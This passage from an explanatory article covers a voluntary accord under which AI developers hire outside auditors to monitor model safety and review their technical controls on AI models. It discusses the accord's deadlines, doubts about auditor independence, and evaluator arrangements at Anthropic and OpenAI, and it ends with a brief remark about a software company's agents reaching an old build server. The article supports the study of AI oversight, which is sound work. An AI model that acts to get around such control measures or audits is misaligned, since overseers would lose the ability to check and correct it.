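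The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In the latest report, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, from 6 December, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

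Given the timetable, the first round is unlikely to measure much. If the standards take effect at the end of January and the committees meet by then, the committees can check that the standards exist but will have little evidence of whether they work. Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires. A developer could keep the promise by hiring a team to attack its control setup for three months, or just by paying a firm to read its policies.

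Two of the companies had already started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But the six METR employees use Anthropic's offices and equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Withholding details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the redactions are justified. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators.

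OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of the evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Publishing the tests' scope, the number of attempts and every failure that is safe to disclose would let sceptics judge the work without trusting the people who did it.

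The software company would still have to do most of its own testing after a thorough audit of the developer, because the auditor would examine how the developer controls its models. The software company chose what its agents can reach, and it could have found the old build server only by reviewing its own permissions.
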